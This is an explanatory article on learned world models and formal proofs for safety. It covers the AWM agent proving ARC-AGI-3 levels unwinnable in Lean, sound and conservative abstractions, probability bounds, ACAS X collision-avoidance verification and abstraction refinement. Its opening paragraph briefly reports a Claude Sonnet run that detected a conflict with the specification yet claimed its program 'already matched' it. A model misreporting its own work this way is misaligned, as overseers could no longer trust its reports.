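The language models never added the missing rule to the program, even with 54 genuine examples of it and 12 rounds of revision. They encoded the rule immediately when the description included it. One Claude Sonnet run detected the conflict but concluded that its program "already matched the specification". These experiments mostly used GPT-5.4 models, and newer agents can do better.

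### From exploration to Lean

Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, gave their agent no rules at all. Their system, AWM, learns to play ARC-AGI-3, a set of video-game-like puzzles in which, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* explains, players must explore and set their own goals. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had already built an agent that writes a Python model of each game, checks it against past observations and plans with it. AWM adds formal proofs. It works in three stages:

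1. **Explore and prototype.** The agent plays and writes each hypothesis as a small Python program, with a checker that returns "true", "false" or "not applicable" for any recorded move. After each batch of moves, the system checks every hypothesis against the whole record. It blocks further play until the agent has revised or withdrawn any that fail.
2. **Structure and simplify.** The agent sorts the hypotheses into types of object and rules, and merges rules that describe the same mechanism. A merged rule must agree with the record and still reject the deliberately corrupted moves that the old rules rejected.
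3. **Formalise and prove.** The agent translates the model into Lean, which replays recorded wins and checks proofs about what the rules permit.

In one game, buttons move coloured tiles. The agent first wrote 11 hypotheses about four kinds of button. It then noticed that every button only rearranges tiles, and replaced all 11 with one rule. On a test set of 120 corrupted moves, the old hypotheses rejected 55, and the new rule rejected those 55 and 21 more.

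The merged rule also makes it obvious that rearranging tiles never changes the number of each colour. So if somebody recolours the only yellow tile and a slot needs yellow, no sequence of clicks can win. In tests on levels altered like this, merging the rules cut the median proof from about 76 lines to 28.

Simplifying a model can also make it more accurate. In another game, the agent had a rule that walking into a wall uses energy, but the rule applied only to the two levels where the agent had seen this happen. The merged rule applied to every level. On screens the agent had never seen, the model then accepted over 99 per cent of valid moves, up from about 70 per cent.

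With Claude Opus 5, AWM cleared all 183 levels of the 25 public games, and Lean replayed a winning sequence for each. A replay shows only that the Lean model matches the record on the parts of the game that the model represents. The agent left 63 of its 283 rules out of Lean, including two that describe the budget display in the tile game. Playing well does not require proofs, since GPT-6 Astra also scored 100 on these games with a harness that lets it run code.

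### Proving that a level cannot be won

An agent can prove that a level is winnable by finding one winning sequence of moves. To prove that the level is unwinnable, it has to rule out every legal sequence, including those it never tried. A safety proof makes the same kind of claim, that no legal sequence leads to an accident.

Many levels have a budget, so AWM often proves impossibility by showing that every win costs too much. It looks for a potential function V, which assigns each state w a number no greater than the cost of winning from there. V must satisfy two conditions:

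- V(w) ≤ cost(w, a) + V(w′) for every legal action a that leads from w to w′.
- V(w) ≤ 0 if w is a winning state.

Suppose a winning sequence has costs c₁ to cₙ. Applying the first condition at each step gives V(w₀) ≤ c₁ + V(w₁) ≤ c₁ + c₂ + V(w₂), and so on to the end, where V is at most zero. So the total cost is at least V(w₀). If V(w₀) exceeds the budget, the level cannot be won.

For example, suppose the exit is 25 squares away, each move costs one unit, and a single fuel can refunds ten. Let V be the distance to the exit, minus ten while the can is still there. An ordinary move costs one unit and reduces V by at most one. A move that collects the can costs 1 − 10 = −9 units and raises V by at least nine. Both kinds of move satisfy the first condition, so every win costs at least 15 units. The proof does not list any routes, and walls can't invalidate it because they only make routes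 longer.

Pan and colleagues tested this on two rearranged levels of a game in which a block moves around a grid and casts spells to change size, teleport or shoot. They first searched the game's own program exhaustively, covering 905,587 configurations of one level and 1,423,609 of the other. Winning required at least 19 units on one level and 36 on the other. They then set the budgets at 18 and 35, so neither level could be won.

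AWM, running on Claude Opus 5.5, played each level in three runs, as did Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra with ordinary coding tools. Each run allowed up to eight attempts, and after each attempt the researchers asked the agent whether the level could be won. A bound in the table is the agent's figure for the fewest units needed to win. The researchers also accepted figures that were one unit too high only because the agent had counted a unit for the winning move, which uses none.

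| System | Proofs that Lean accepted | Runs that claimed impossibility | Correct bounds before feedback | Correct bounds after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The researchers gave AWM a Lean template and asked it for a Lean proof after every attempt, but told the other agents to argue in whatever form they liked, so the table doesn't show that Claude or Astra could not have written such proofs. The bounds are a fairer comparison, though each system had only six runs. On the first level, for example, Astra found a route with a cost of 22 units and assumed without proof that this was the lowest possible cost.

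### Two valid proofs with the wrong bound

Before feedback, two of AWM's six proofs gave a bound that was too high. Lean had accepted both, and both were valid for the models the agent had written. But each model left out moves that the game allowed.

One run proved a minimum of 20 on the level where the true minimum is 19. In its model, the block could collect fuel by walking onto it but not by growing over it. The game allows both, and the route that achieves 19 depends on growing. On the other level, where the true minimum is 36, a run proved a minimum of 47. Some terrain had blocked a shot, and the agent wrongly concluded that shots have a limited range.

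Both runs still gave the right result, because the true minimum was also over the budget. With a budget of 40, the second proof would have led to the false conclusion that a winnable level was impossible. If the exit had been a dangerous state, Lean would have accepted a proof that the system was safe even though it could reach that state.

The researchers then told the agents in these two runs only that a cheaper win existed. Within four more attempts, each agent had found its faulty rule, corrected it and produced a new proof with the right bound. This is encouraging because the agents had to work out for themselves which rule to change. But the researchers could give that hint only because they had searched the whole game, whereas in a hospital the equivalent information might come from an accident that the proof had ruled out.

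### How much of the game must the model cover?

An impossibility proof about the model also holds for the real game if the model allows every move that the real game allows. Pan and colleagues use a weaker condition called sufficient cover, which requires the model to reproduce, step by step, every optimal winning sequence in the real environment. In a game with a budget, the optimal sequences are the wins that use the least of the budget.

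Suppose the model is a sufficient cover and has no winning sequence. If the real level could be won, it would have an optimal winning sequence, and the model would reproduce it. This contradicts the assumption that the model has none, so the real level cannot be won. The model may omit any number of other moves, such as detours that no optimal winning sequence uses.

This makes the condition easier to meet but harder to check, because checking it requires knowing the easiest wins, and anyone who knows those already knows whether the level can be won. If no win exists, every model meets the condition, because there is nothing to reproduce. Full coverage is a stricter requirement, but an engineer can check it one rule at a time without knowing which sequences are dangerous. For a world model used in safety, sufficient cover would mean including at least the easiest routes to disaster, which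 the proof is supposed to help find.

Pan and colleagues therefore checked the proofs against the game itself. They generated every move the game allowed within the budget and tested whether the invariant or potential function still satisfied its conditions. Five of the six proofs eventually passed, including two based on models that the agents had corrected after feedback. On the harder level, all three models lacked some real moves, such as turning in place when something blocks the way, so the researchers had to extend the potential functions to cover them. They ran these checks afterwards with ordinary programs, so Lean verified the proofs about the models but not the whole connection between the models and the game.

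The sixth proof failed even though its bound was exactly right, because its model let the block collect fuel in places where the game does not and left out a refund. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind it applies to the real system.

For the tile game, the researchers did more of the checking in Lean. They exported all 7,500 configurations that one unwinnable level can reach, with the 52,500 moves between them, and Lean confirmed that each move met the assumptions of the proof. They still had to assume that the exported list was correct.

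### Finding the faulty rule

A program has named rules, so a proof about it can come with a list of the rules the proof uses. If the conclusion is false in the real environment, at least one of those rules must be wrong there. To test whether such a list helps, Pan and colleagues put one error at a time into a correct model and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the faulty model, a valid proof about it, and access to the game. Claude had to find a move that the game handled differently from the model.

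On the easier level, with 50 moves, Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 runs without the list and 29 of 42 with it. Naming the faulty rule raised the number of successes only to 30. Without the list, Claude did little better than random play, which found a conflict in 12 runs. On the harder level, where random play found no conflicts, the list raised Claude's successes from one to three out of 21, even though Claude had 5,000 moves.

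The list helps engineers focus a limited testing budget on the assumptions that the safety claim depends on. It helps less with mechanisms that nobody has noticed, because no rule on the list describes them.

The researchers also tested which errors Lean can catch by putting several kinds of error into three models and their proofs. The Lean-based procedure rejected all 12 invalid certificates, all three mismatches between the Python and Lean versions, and all three bounds with the inequality reversed. A separate audit flagged all six vacuous statements. These checks caught none of the 18 incorrect rules and none of the six theorems about the wrong goal or an outdated model.

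### When nobody can search the real system

The strongest evidence for AWM comes from games small enough to search completely. Aguilar Martín could likewise prove one generated program correct by checking all 5,478 reachable states of tic-tac-toe. But if a computer can search every state of the real system, it can answer the safety question without a learned model. The method would be most valuable where such a search is impossible, but nobody can check the proofs there as Pan and colleagues did.

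The games are also deterministic, so a single contradiction shows that a rule is wrong. In medicine, one patient getting worse after a treatment does not refute the rule that the treatment usually helps. AWM's requirement that no hypothesis may ever fail would stop a medical project almost immediately. A statistical test would have to replace that requirement, and rare harms would be easy to miss for the reason Aguilar Martín describes.

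Hidden information causes further difficulty, for example in medicine, where a doctor never sees the full state of a patient. Aguilar Martín tried a version of tic-tac-toe that hides some information from the players. A program written without the rule for what is hidden predicted every move correctly from the full board, but correctly worked out the possible hidden states in only 18 per cent of cases. Tests on the full board could not reveal this error.

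Exploration is also much easier in a game. AWM used 24,604 moves to learn the 25 games, including moves in failed attempts, after which it started again. It could shoot at a wall to find out what happens, but the operators of a power grid would not let it cause a blackout to test a rule.

Explicit rules still have advantages in such settings. The AWM models have a median of ten rules each, few enough for a person to read. A model of a hospital would be far longer, but specialists could each check the part they know. Rules can also reveal that the environment has changed. When Pan and colleagues altered what a click does in one game, none of the 4,031 recorded moves fit the old rules. The change was large, with each click affecting 110 or 146 cells instead of 38, and the rules could reveal it only after a move. Still, a controller that checked each move against its rules could switch to a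 safe default as soon as one didn't fit.

The approach seems most promising for systems that people have built from discrete rules, such as communication protocols, warehouse software and safety interlocks. The AI then recovers or formalises existing rules, and engineers can often check any case they doubt by running the real software, which they can't do for a model of an epidemic.

Without a reference, it matters which way the learned model is likely to be wrong. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) shows how to learn two models from the same observations. The pessimistic model allows an action only where it would work under every explanation that fits the data, while the optimistic model allows it where it would work under at least one. Any plan found in the pessimistic model works in reality, and if the optimistic model contains no plan, none exists.

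A proof that something cannot happen therefore needs the optimistic model. When the shot failed in AWM's game, either range or terrain could have been the reason. An optimistic learner would have kept both explanations and continued to allow long shots over clear ground, so it could not have used the failed shot to rule out the more efficient route. But an optimistic model is dangerous for proving that a plan will succeed. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) gives the example of a model that gets every effect right but allows any action at any time. Its plans can fail even though it agrees with every successful action on record.

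Aineto and Scala's guarantees assume that the system is deterministic, that the learner observes the whole state, and that people have already listed every relevant variable. If nobody has listed a second pipe into a water tank, even the optimistic model will leave out the water from that pipe.

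## How does a conservative model make a proof easier?

A conservative model allows everything the real or detailed system can do, and possibly more. The optimistic action models of the last section are one kind, since they allow every action that the evidence has not ruled out. In a learned model, the extra possibilities come from ignorance. Engineers also add them deliberately, because a model that allows more can be much simpler. A weather simulator may need thousands of lines of code to calculate how much rain runs into a tank in a given minute, whereas "between 0 and 10 litres flow in each minute" takes one line. That line also allows many weather patterns that could never occur, but a proof that holds for every pattern it allows also holds for the real ones.

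### What carries over to the detailed model

A simple model supports conclusions about a detailed one if it is a sound abstraction, which means that every behaviour of the detailed model has a counterpart in the simple one. Let F(x) be the set of states that the detailed model allows after state x, with the controller's choice of action built in, and let G(a) be the same for the simple model. Let R(x, a) mean that the simple state a stands for the detailed state x. The simple model is a sound abstraction if it meets three conditions:

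1. For every permitted starting state x of the detailed model, the simple model has a permitted starting state a with R(x, a).
2. If R(x, a) holds and x′ is in F(x), then G(a) contains some a′ with R(x′, a′).
3. If R(x, a) holds and x violates the specification, then the simple model marks a as a violation too.

Suppose someone has proved that the simple model never reaches a marked state. Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be any rollout of the detailed model. By condition 1, some starting state a₀ of the simple model stands for x₀. By condition 2, the simple model can step from a₀ to a state a₁ that stands for x₁, then to an a₂ that stands for x₂, and by induction it can follow the detailed rollout for any number of steps. If some xₙ violated the specification, condition 3 would make aₙ a marked state that the simple model can reach, which contradicts the proof. So the detailed model never violates the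 specification.

Claims that something is possible do not carry over from the simple model to the detailed one, because condition 2 lets the simple model include steps that have no counterpart in the detailed one. Suppose a fire brigade relies on the tank and wants to know whether rain can refill it from empty to 50 litres in five minutes. It can in the simple model, where 10 litres may arrive every minute, but in the weather simulator the tank might stay empty through a month of drought. For the same reason, a violation in the simple model may be a false alarm.

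Condition 2 can be harder to meet when the controller uses information that the simple model leaves out. The tank's controller reads only the water level, which both models contain, so it acts identically in both. If it also used a weather forecast, which the simple model lacks, an engineer would have to let the simple model's controller take any action that the real one might take at that water level. A capable AI's decisions may depend on many such missing details, so a proof in a simple model often has to allow the AI any action within fixed limits and can't rely on its good judgement.

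Dalrymple and colleagues define sound abstraction for models with probabilities too. Roughly, if an engineer runs the detailed model for one step and translates the result into the simple model's terms, the simple model must allow that outcome when it takes one step from the translated starting state. They also suggest building physical models in layers, just as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. This works because sound abstractions chain together. If the fluid model soundly abstracts the molecular model, and the molecular model soundly abstracts the atomic one, then a claim that something never happens in the fluid model also holds for the atomic model, without anyone comparing the two directly.

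### Replacing a weather simulator with one fact

The tank from the earlier example holds 100 litres, starts at 80 or less and loses 15 litres in any minute that begins at 80 or more. This time its water comes from a roof, and a weather simulator with 300 on/off variables determines the inflow. Like the 300 switches, these variables have far too many combinations for a program to list.

The simple model leaves out the weather and allows any inflow from 0 to 10 litres each minute. A simple state with a level of 70 litres stands for every detailed state with that level, whatever the weather. The proof has the same two cases as before, levels below 80 and levels from 80 to 90, and uses none of the 300 weather variables.

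They do appear in the proof that the simple model is a sound abstraction. Condition 2 requires that

0 ≤ inflow(w) ≤ 10 for every weather state w.

This claim is about single minutes, so proving it doesn't require following the weather through time. How hard the proof is depends on how the simulator calculates the inflow. Suppose each of the 300 variables records whether one patch of roof is wet, and each wet patch contributes 0.03 litres a minute. Then it takes one line to prove that the inflow cannot exceed 300 × 0.03 = 9 litres a minute.

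Perhaps some patches can never be wet at the same time, in which case the true maximum is lower. Finding it could be a search problem as hard as the logic puzzles mentioned earlier. But any upper bound of 10 or less is enough for the tank proof, and much of the work saved comes from being able to stop at a crude bound.

A bound may also fail for some combinations of variables that the simulator can represent but never reaches, such as snow on a hot day. The engineer then needs an invariant to exclude those combinations, so the proof again requires some reasoning about time. If the simulator is a neural network, a verifier has to bound its output over all its inputs, though only for a single pass. An engineer could also add a line of code that reduces any output above 10 to 10. That would make the bound trivial to prove, but it wouldn't show that real rainfall stays within the limit.

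### People and other parts that resist modelling

Some parts of the world have no adequate detailed model to simplify. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and point out that an accurate one would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose a nondeterministic model that lists what each person might do. Some of the listed behaviours may involve chance, and with several people the verifier must prove that the specification holds for every combination of their behaviours.

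Suppose a caretaker sometimes tops up the tank with a hose that delivers at most one litre a minute. The model allows anything from 0 to 1 litre from the hose in any minute. With at most 9 litres from the roof, the total is still at most 10, so the old proof applies unchanged. The proof covers a caretaker who keeps to a routine, one who forgets to turn the hose off, and one who is trying to flood the building. Ten caretakers with four possible routines each would have about a million combinations of routines, but if their hoses shared a supply pipe limited to one litre a minute, the same proof would cover them all.

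Now suppose the caretaker can also shut the drain by hand. Starting from 80 litres, the tank can overflow in the third minute, so it is impossible to prove that it won't. This failure is useful because the designers learn from it that they should lock the drain valve. Like the narrow inlet pipe described earlier, the lock ensures that an assumption about people holds, so no one has to predict what they will do.

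This approach works well when safety depends on a person's physical actions and equipment restricts what they can do. It is much less promising when the harm is psychological. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A model that allows every reaction to a message allows a disastrous reaction even to "good morning", so the verifier could never approve any message. Excluding such reactions would require establishing which messages can cause which reactions, and nondeterminism was supposed to make that psychological knowledge unnecessary.

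A commenter in an online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper objects more generally that a conservative model gains little, because most of the difficulty is in predicting the world at all well. For example, a model that judges software has to distinguish safe programs from programs with undiscovered security holes. If it allowed for a hole in every program, nobody could run anything. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. This goes too far, since engineers have built useful ones for pilots and aircraft, as described below. But both commenters are right that a list of possibilities helps only if it leaves out enough of the harmful ones, which requires knowledge.

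### Ranges of probability

A modeller can give a range of probabilities, which is less precise than a single probability but more informative than a list of possible outcomes. Such ranges arise when somebody simplifies a model. Suppose a pump fails with a probability of 0.0001 per step in dry weather and 0.0003 in a storm. An engineer who removes the weather from the model can no longer give one correct probability, but can say that it always lies between 0.0001 and 0.0003.

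If the probability of failure is p at every step, the probability of at least one failure in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps this gives a failure probability of about 9.5 per cent for p = 0.0001 and about 26 per cent for p = 0.0003. A verifier has to report the higher figure. The bound of 26 per cent holds even if the steps are not independent and the probability varies, as long as the pump's chance of surviving each step is at least 0.9997 whatever has happened before. Its chance of surviving all 1,000 steps is then at least 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent.

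The simplification makes the bound looser. If it storms in only 100 of the 1,000 steps, the detailed model gives a risk of about 11 per cent. The simple model allows for a storm that never ends, so its bound is more than twice as high.

In a larger model, the verifier works backwards. Let Wₙ(s) be the highest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps from state s. It equals 1 if s is already unsafe. For a safe state, W₀(s) is 0, and

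Wₙ₊₁(s) = the maximum, over all permitted probabilities p, of Σ p(s′) Wₙ(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. When the permitted probabilities are ranges, the maximum is easy to find. Suppose a machine's next state is normal with a probability between 0.70 and 0.90, strained with one between 0.05 and 0.30, and failed with one between 0.01 and 0.05. The worst later risk is 0 from normal, 0.1 from strained and 1 from failed. The verifier first gives every state its lowest probability, which leaves 0.24 to distribute. The failed state takes 0.04 and reaches its upper limit. The strained state takes the other 0.20 and reaches 0.25. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.075.

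This calculation lets the probabilities change at every step, so its result can be more pessimistic than if they were unknown but constant. Take a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If the probability is constant, the chance of getting exactly one head in two tosses is at most 0.5. If it can change after the first toss, the chance can be as high as 0.6, because whichever side comes up first, the other side can then have a probability of 0.6. The more cautious assumption is usually easier to compute with, since the verifier does not have to keep track of the earlier probability.

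Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to refer to a single world model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. A distribution gives a less pessimistic answer than a set but requires more evidence. Someone who thought the pump's constant failure probability was equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0003 per step would calculate a risk of about 18 per cent over 1,000 steps. They would need a reason to think the two values equally likely, whereas the 26 per cent bound requires only that the probability be at most 0.0003.

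### Proving the parts separately

The proof about the roof and the tank already has two parts. The weather simulator guarantees at most 10 litres a minute, and the tank proof assumes that limit. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Each assumption is a small conservative model of everything outside the part being checked. If 300 switches split into ten parts of 30 with simple interfaces, each part has about a billion states, so ten separate searches cover about 11 billion states instead of 2 × 10⁹⁰.

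Two parts of a system can each rely on an assumption about the other without making the proof circular. Suppose a pump keeps its flow at or below 10 litres a minute as long as the level sensor has read correctly up to the previous minute. The sensor reads correctly as long as the flow has never exceeded 10 litres a minute, because a stronger flow would flood it. If both start out working, correct readings up to one minute ensure a safe flow in the next minute, which ensures a correct reading in that minute, and so on by induction.

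The same pattern fails for claims that something will eventually happen. Suppose the pump starts once the valve has opened, and the valve opens once the pump has started. Both statements are true if neither event ever happens, so they do not prove that water will flow.

Probabilities of failure combine in a similar way. If each of ten parts breaks its guarantee with a probability of at most 0.001, the probability that any of them does is at most 0.01, whether or not the failures are related. Backups require more care because their combined guarantee depends on whether the failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components that each fail at a rate of at most 1/n. If the failures are independent, both components fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Two independent sensors that each miss one obstacle in a thousand would therefore both miss the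 same obstacle only once in a million. If fog can blind both sensors at once, their failures are not independent, and the guarantee is still only one in a thousand.

Aviation has been an important testing ground for such methods. Symbolaris' *Case Study* describes a compositional proof for a manoeuvre in which aircraft avoid each other by flying as if around a roundabout. The manoeuvre's designers could choose one that suited the proof, whereas it is harder to prove something about a system that other people designed for practical use.

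### The collision avoidance system ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace the collision avoidance system that large passenger aircraft carry today. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites performance standards that the industry body RTCA has since written for two versions. While developing ACAS X, the FAA sponsored a team from Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins universities to examine its safety. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues set out the method and a first test in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

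ACAS X tells a pilot to climb, to descend or to avoid doing one of them, but never to turn. It chooses among 16 such advisories by looking up scores in a table and interpolating between entries. A computer calculated the table in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. The table divides the possible situations into more than 29 million regions, and the team considered a direct proof about it intractable.

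They instead built a separate, much simpler model of two aircraft and proved which advice is safe in which situations. The specification is that the other aircraft, called the intruder, never comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the pilot's own aircraft. In other words, the intruder must stay outside a flat cylinder around it. The model makes these assumptions about motion:

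- The intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed and climbs or descends at a constant rate.
- The pilot's own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- For up to five seconds after an ordinary advisory, the pilot may not yet have responded. Until then, the aircraft may accelerate upwards or downwards at any rate up to a limit, typically a third or a half of g, the acceleration due to gravity.
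- After that, the pilot accelerates in the advised direction at g/4 or more until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed, and may go beyond it.

The model is therefore conservative about the vertical motion of the pilot's own aircraft, for which it allows infinitely many paths, but not about the intruder, which in reality can turn or level off. It also doesn't include a pilot who ignores the advice. The team mentions a 2002 collision over Überlingen that followed conflicting instructions from the older system and air traffic control.

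A single path is enough to deal with all the others. Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. The pilot who complies as weakly as the model allows accelerates at exactly g/4 and then climbs at exactly 25 feet a second. Every other compliant path lies above this one. If the intruder is always below or to the side of the cylinder as it moves along the lowest path, it is therefore safe from all of them. If a is the acceleration, v the starting vertical speed and u the advised one, the height gained after t seconds on this path is

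- vt + at²/2 until the aircraft reaches the advised speed,
- ut − (u − v)²/(2a) after that.

For example, suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height and approaching each other at 800 feet a second. A pilot who responds at once gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds, so the advice is provably safe if the aircraft start more than about 4,900 feet apart. Now suppose the pilot takes three seconds to respond and may accelerate downwards at g/3 in the meantime. On the lowest possible path, the aircraft takes about 17 seconds to gain 100 feet, and the safe distance grows to about 14,100 feet. Nearly all of the increase comes from allowing for the worst possible behaviour by the pilot during those three seconds.

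The team used the theorem prover KeYmaera to check that no near-collision can occur as long as every advisory passes this test when the system issues it. The theorem covers encounters of any length, with any number of changes in advice. The team described the safe region in two ways and proved them equivalent. The first refers to every future moment, which makes the theorem easier to prove. The second is a list of inequalities about the present positions and speeds, which a computer can check quickly.

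### What the comparison found

The team could now check each entry in the ACAS X table with a little arithmetic, without simulating any flights. The first test covered 4,461,600 head-on situations, and the advice failed the condition in 44,306 of them, or about 1 per cent. In 11,524 of these the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to help. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been provably safe.

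*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) extended the comparison to every grid point in a newer version of the table, more than 648 billion in all. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) then allowed for later corrections, in a computation that took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. The table shows the situations in which the system's advice failed the condition even though a provably safe alternative existed.

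| Version of ACAS X | Condition | Failures with a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Run 12, head-on only | Safe if followed forever, immediate response | 32,782 |
| Run 13 | Safe if followed forever, immediate response | 15.6 billion |
| Run 13 | Safe if followed forever, three-second delay | 15.2 billion |
| Run 13 | Safe, or later advice can still make it safe | 32 million to 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations |

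The 2015 paper gives the 15 billion failures as 2.3 or 2.4 per cent of all grid points. The 2016 paper reports similar numbers but states that this check covered only the situations in which no advisory was already in force. There were about 196 billion of these, so the rate would be nearly 8 per cent.

Most of these failures were not dangerous. To avoid disturbing pilots, ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it a few seconds later if the danger persists. The condition was therefore too strict, as the team learned when they showed the developers their first results. They then calculated the highest and lowest paths the aircraft could follow under the first advisory, and checked whether the strongest later advice could still prevent a near-collision. This check removed the great majority of the failures. It required a more complicated model and new proofs, but the model was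 still far simpler than ACAS X.

Some of the remaining failures, and some of the earlier ones, revealed real faults. In one case from the 2015 paper, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it and 4,000 feet away is descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, they pass about 22 seconds later with roughly 1,000 feet of vertical separation. ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. A pilot who obeys levels off in the intruder's path, with only 67 feet between them. Jeannin and colleagues traced this largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers then began to improve. The developers' own simulations had independently found some of the other problems.

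The theorem covers the advice inside the safe regions and does not show that ACAS X as a whole is safe. Jeannin and colleagues describe their comparison with the table as a thorough test rather than a verification. They checked the grid points but not the interpolated advice between them, which can differ from the advice at every surrounding point. They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and left out the adjustments the system makes in flight, such as those near the ground.

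The team discussed a more direct use of the safe regions with the developers. Before ACAS X announced its advice, a small program could check it against the inequalities and replace it if it failed. Because the program would check all advice, the guarantee would no longer depend on the table. The same approach could work for systems built by machine learning, since the proof concerns the aircraft and not the method that produced the advice. The program would still need a safe alternative, and in more than 10 billion of the situations in the comparison the team could not prove any advisory safe.

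*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxes the assumption about the intruder. It treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder can change its vertical speed or, in some versions, its direction, within fixed limits. The limits are necessary because an aircraft can't be proved safe from a more manoeuvrable one that is trying to hit it. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the pilot's own aircraft always has some manoeuvre that prevents a near-collision.

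This covers more intruders than the earlier theorem but guarantees less about the pilot. In the earlier model, every way of following the advice was safe, whereas in the game the pilot has to choose a manoeuvre that works. The new claim is partly that such a manoeuvre exists, and a claim about what is possible does not carry over from a model that allows too much. The result therefore holds for real aircraft only if the model gives the intruder at least as much freedom as it really has, and gives the pilot's own aircraft no manoeuvre that it could not fly.

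## When is a conservative model too cautious to be useful?

Extra possibilities make a proof easier only if the system is safe in all of them. The tank in the earlier example holds 100 litres and drains 15 litres in any minute that starts at 80 or more. Suppose the level starts below 80 and water flows at a steady rate within each minute. To be cautious, the engineers raise the maximum inflow in their model from 10 to 20 litres a minute. The level can now rise from just under 80 to just under 100 while the drain is shut. In the next minute another 20 litres can arrive while only 15 leave, and the tank overflows. No prover can prove that the tank is safe in this model, because the claim is false. The real tank may still be safe if it never rains that hard for two minutes in a row.

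One more fact about the rain makes a proof possible again. Suppose that at most 30 litres arrive in any ten minutes, and consider any minute that starts below 80:

- At most 20 litres arrive, so the minute ends below 100.
- If it ends at 80 or more, the drain is open in the second minute. At most 30 litres have arrived so far and 15 have left, so the level is below 80 + 30 − 15 = 95.
- If the level is still 80 or more, the drain stays open for a third minute. At most 30 litres have arrived and 30 have left, so the level is below 80.

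The level therefore returns below 80 within three minutes without passing 100, and the argument starts again from there.

The extra fact makes the model larger, because it now has to record recent inflow. If inflow is measured in whole litres, there are about 211 million permitted histories for the previous nine minutes. But the proof uses only the weaker fact that at most 30 litres arrive in any three minutes. A model of that limit has to record only the previous two minutes, for which there are 386 permitted histories.

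### Removing false alarms one at a time

Computer scientists have automated this kind of repair. The method is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and it works as a loop:

1. Try to prove the claim in a simple conservative model. If this succeeds, the claim also holds in the detailed model.
2. If it fails, take a counterexample, which is a rollout of the simple model that violates the specification.
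3. Check whether the detailed model allows a matching rollout. If it does, the violation is real and somebody has to change the system.
4. If it does not, the counterexample is a false alarm. Add a detail that excludes it and return to step 1.

Step 3 is usually far easier than a full proof because it concerns a single sequence of simple states. *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking* (2010) describes how to find the "failure state" where the sequence breaks down. In the tank example, this is the state "just under 100 litres", which covers every recent history of rain. The tank overflows only if more than 15 litres of rain fall in the next minute. That much can fall after a dry minute, but if the tank has just risen from below 80 litres, about 20 litres of rain have just fallen, and only about 10 more can fall in the next minute. Splitting the state according to how much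 rain has just fallen fixes the problem.

Each round makes some progress. *The Impact of Alternation* (2017) explains that a suitable refinement prevents the same false alarm from returning. Other false alarms may remain, and *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) notes that removing them can take further rounds.

If the system is really unsafe, the loop will always end if it handles the shortest counterexample first, according to *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025). If the system is safe and has finitely many states, the loop also ends, because it can split them only so many times. But it may end by rebuilding the detailed model, since refinement can't produce a short proof if none exists. If each round adds one on/off variable, the number of possible states doubles. Thirty rounds multiply it by about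 a billion, and 300 rounds restore the full weather simulator from the last section.

The loop may never end if the system has infinitely many states. Suppose two empty tanks each gain one litre a minute for any number of minutes, then each lose one litre a minute until the first is empty. The tool has to prove that the second is then empty too. A model that ignores the amounts gives a false alarm for one minute of filling. The tool could exclude it by adding the fact "if the first tank holds one litre, so does the second", but the next false alarm would involve two minutes of filling, the one after that three, and so on. The fact "both tanks always hold the same amount" would prove the claim for any filling time, so whether the loop ends can depend on how the tool generalises from a single false alarm.

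Refinement therefore works best when safety depends on a few facts. The ACAS X team did something similar by hand when they allowed for later corrections to the first advisory, which removed most of the apparent failures. Delgrange proposes that learning agents refine a simple model for verification while they explore. But step 3 needs a detailed model that somebody trusts. No program can determine whether 40 litres of rain could really fall on the roof in two minutes, so engineers have to decide from weather records whether the alarm is false.

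### Safe actions that a checker must refuse

A model can also be too cautious because it leaves out a distinction that matters. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this for robots that plan with a learned internal state. It sorts recorded moves into cells of similar states and actions, then calculates the overlap, which is the share of safe moves whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

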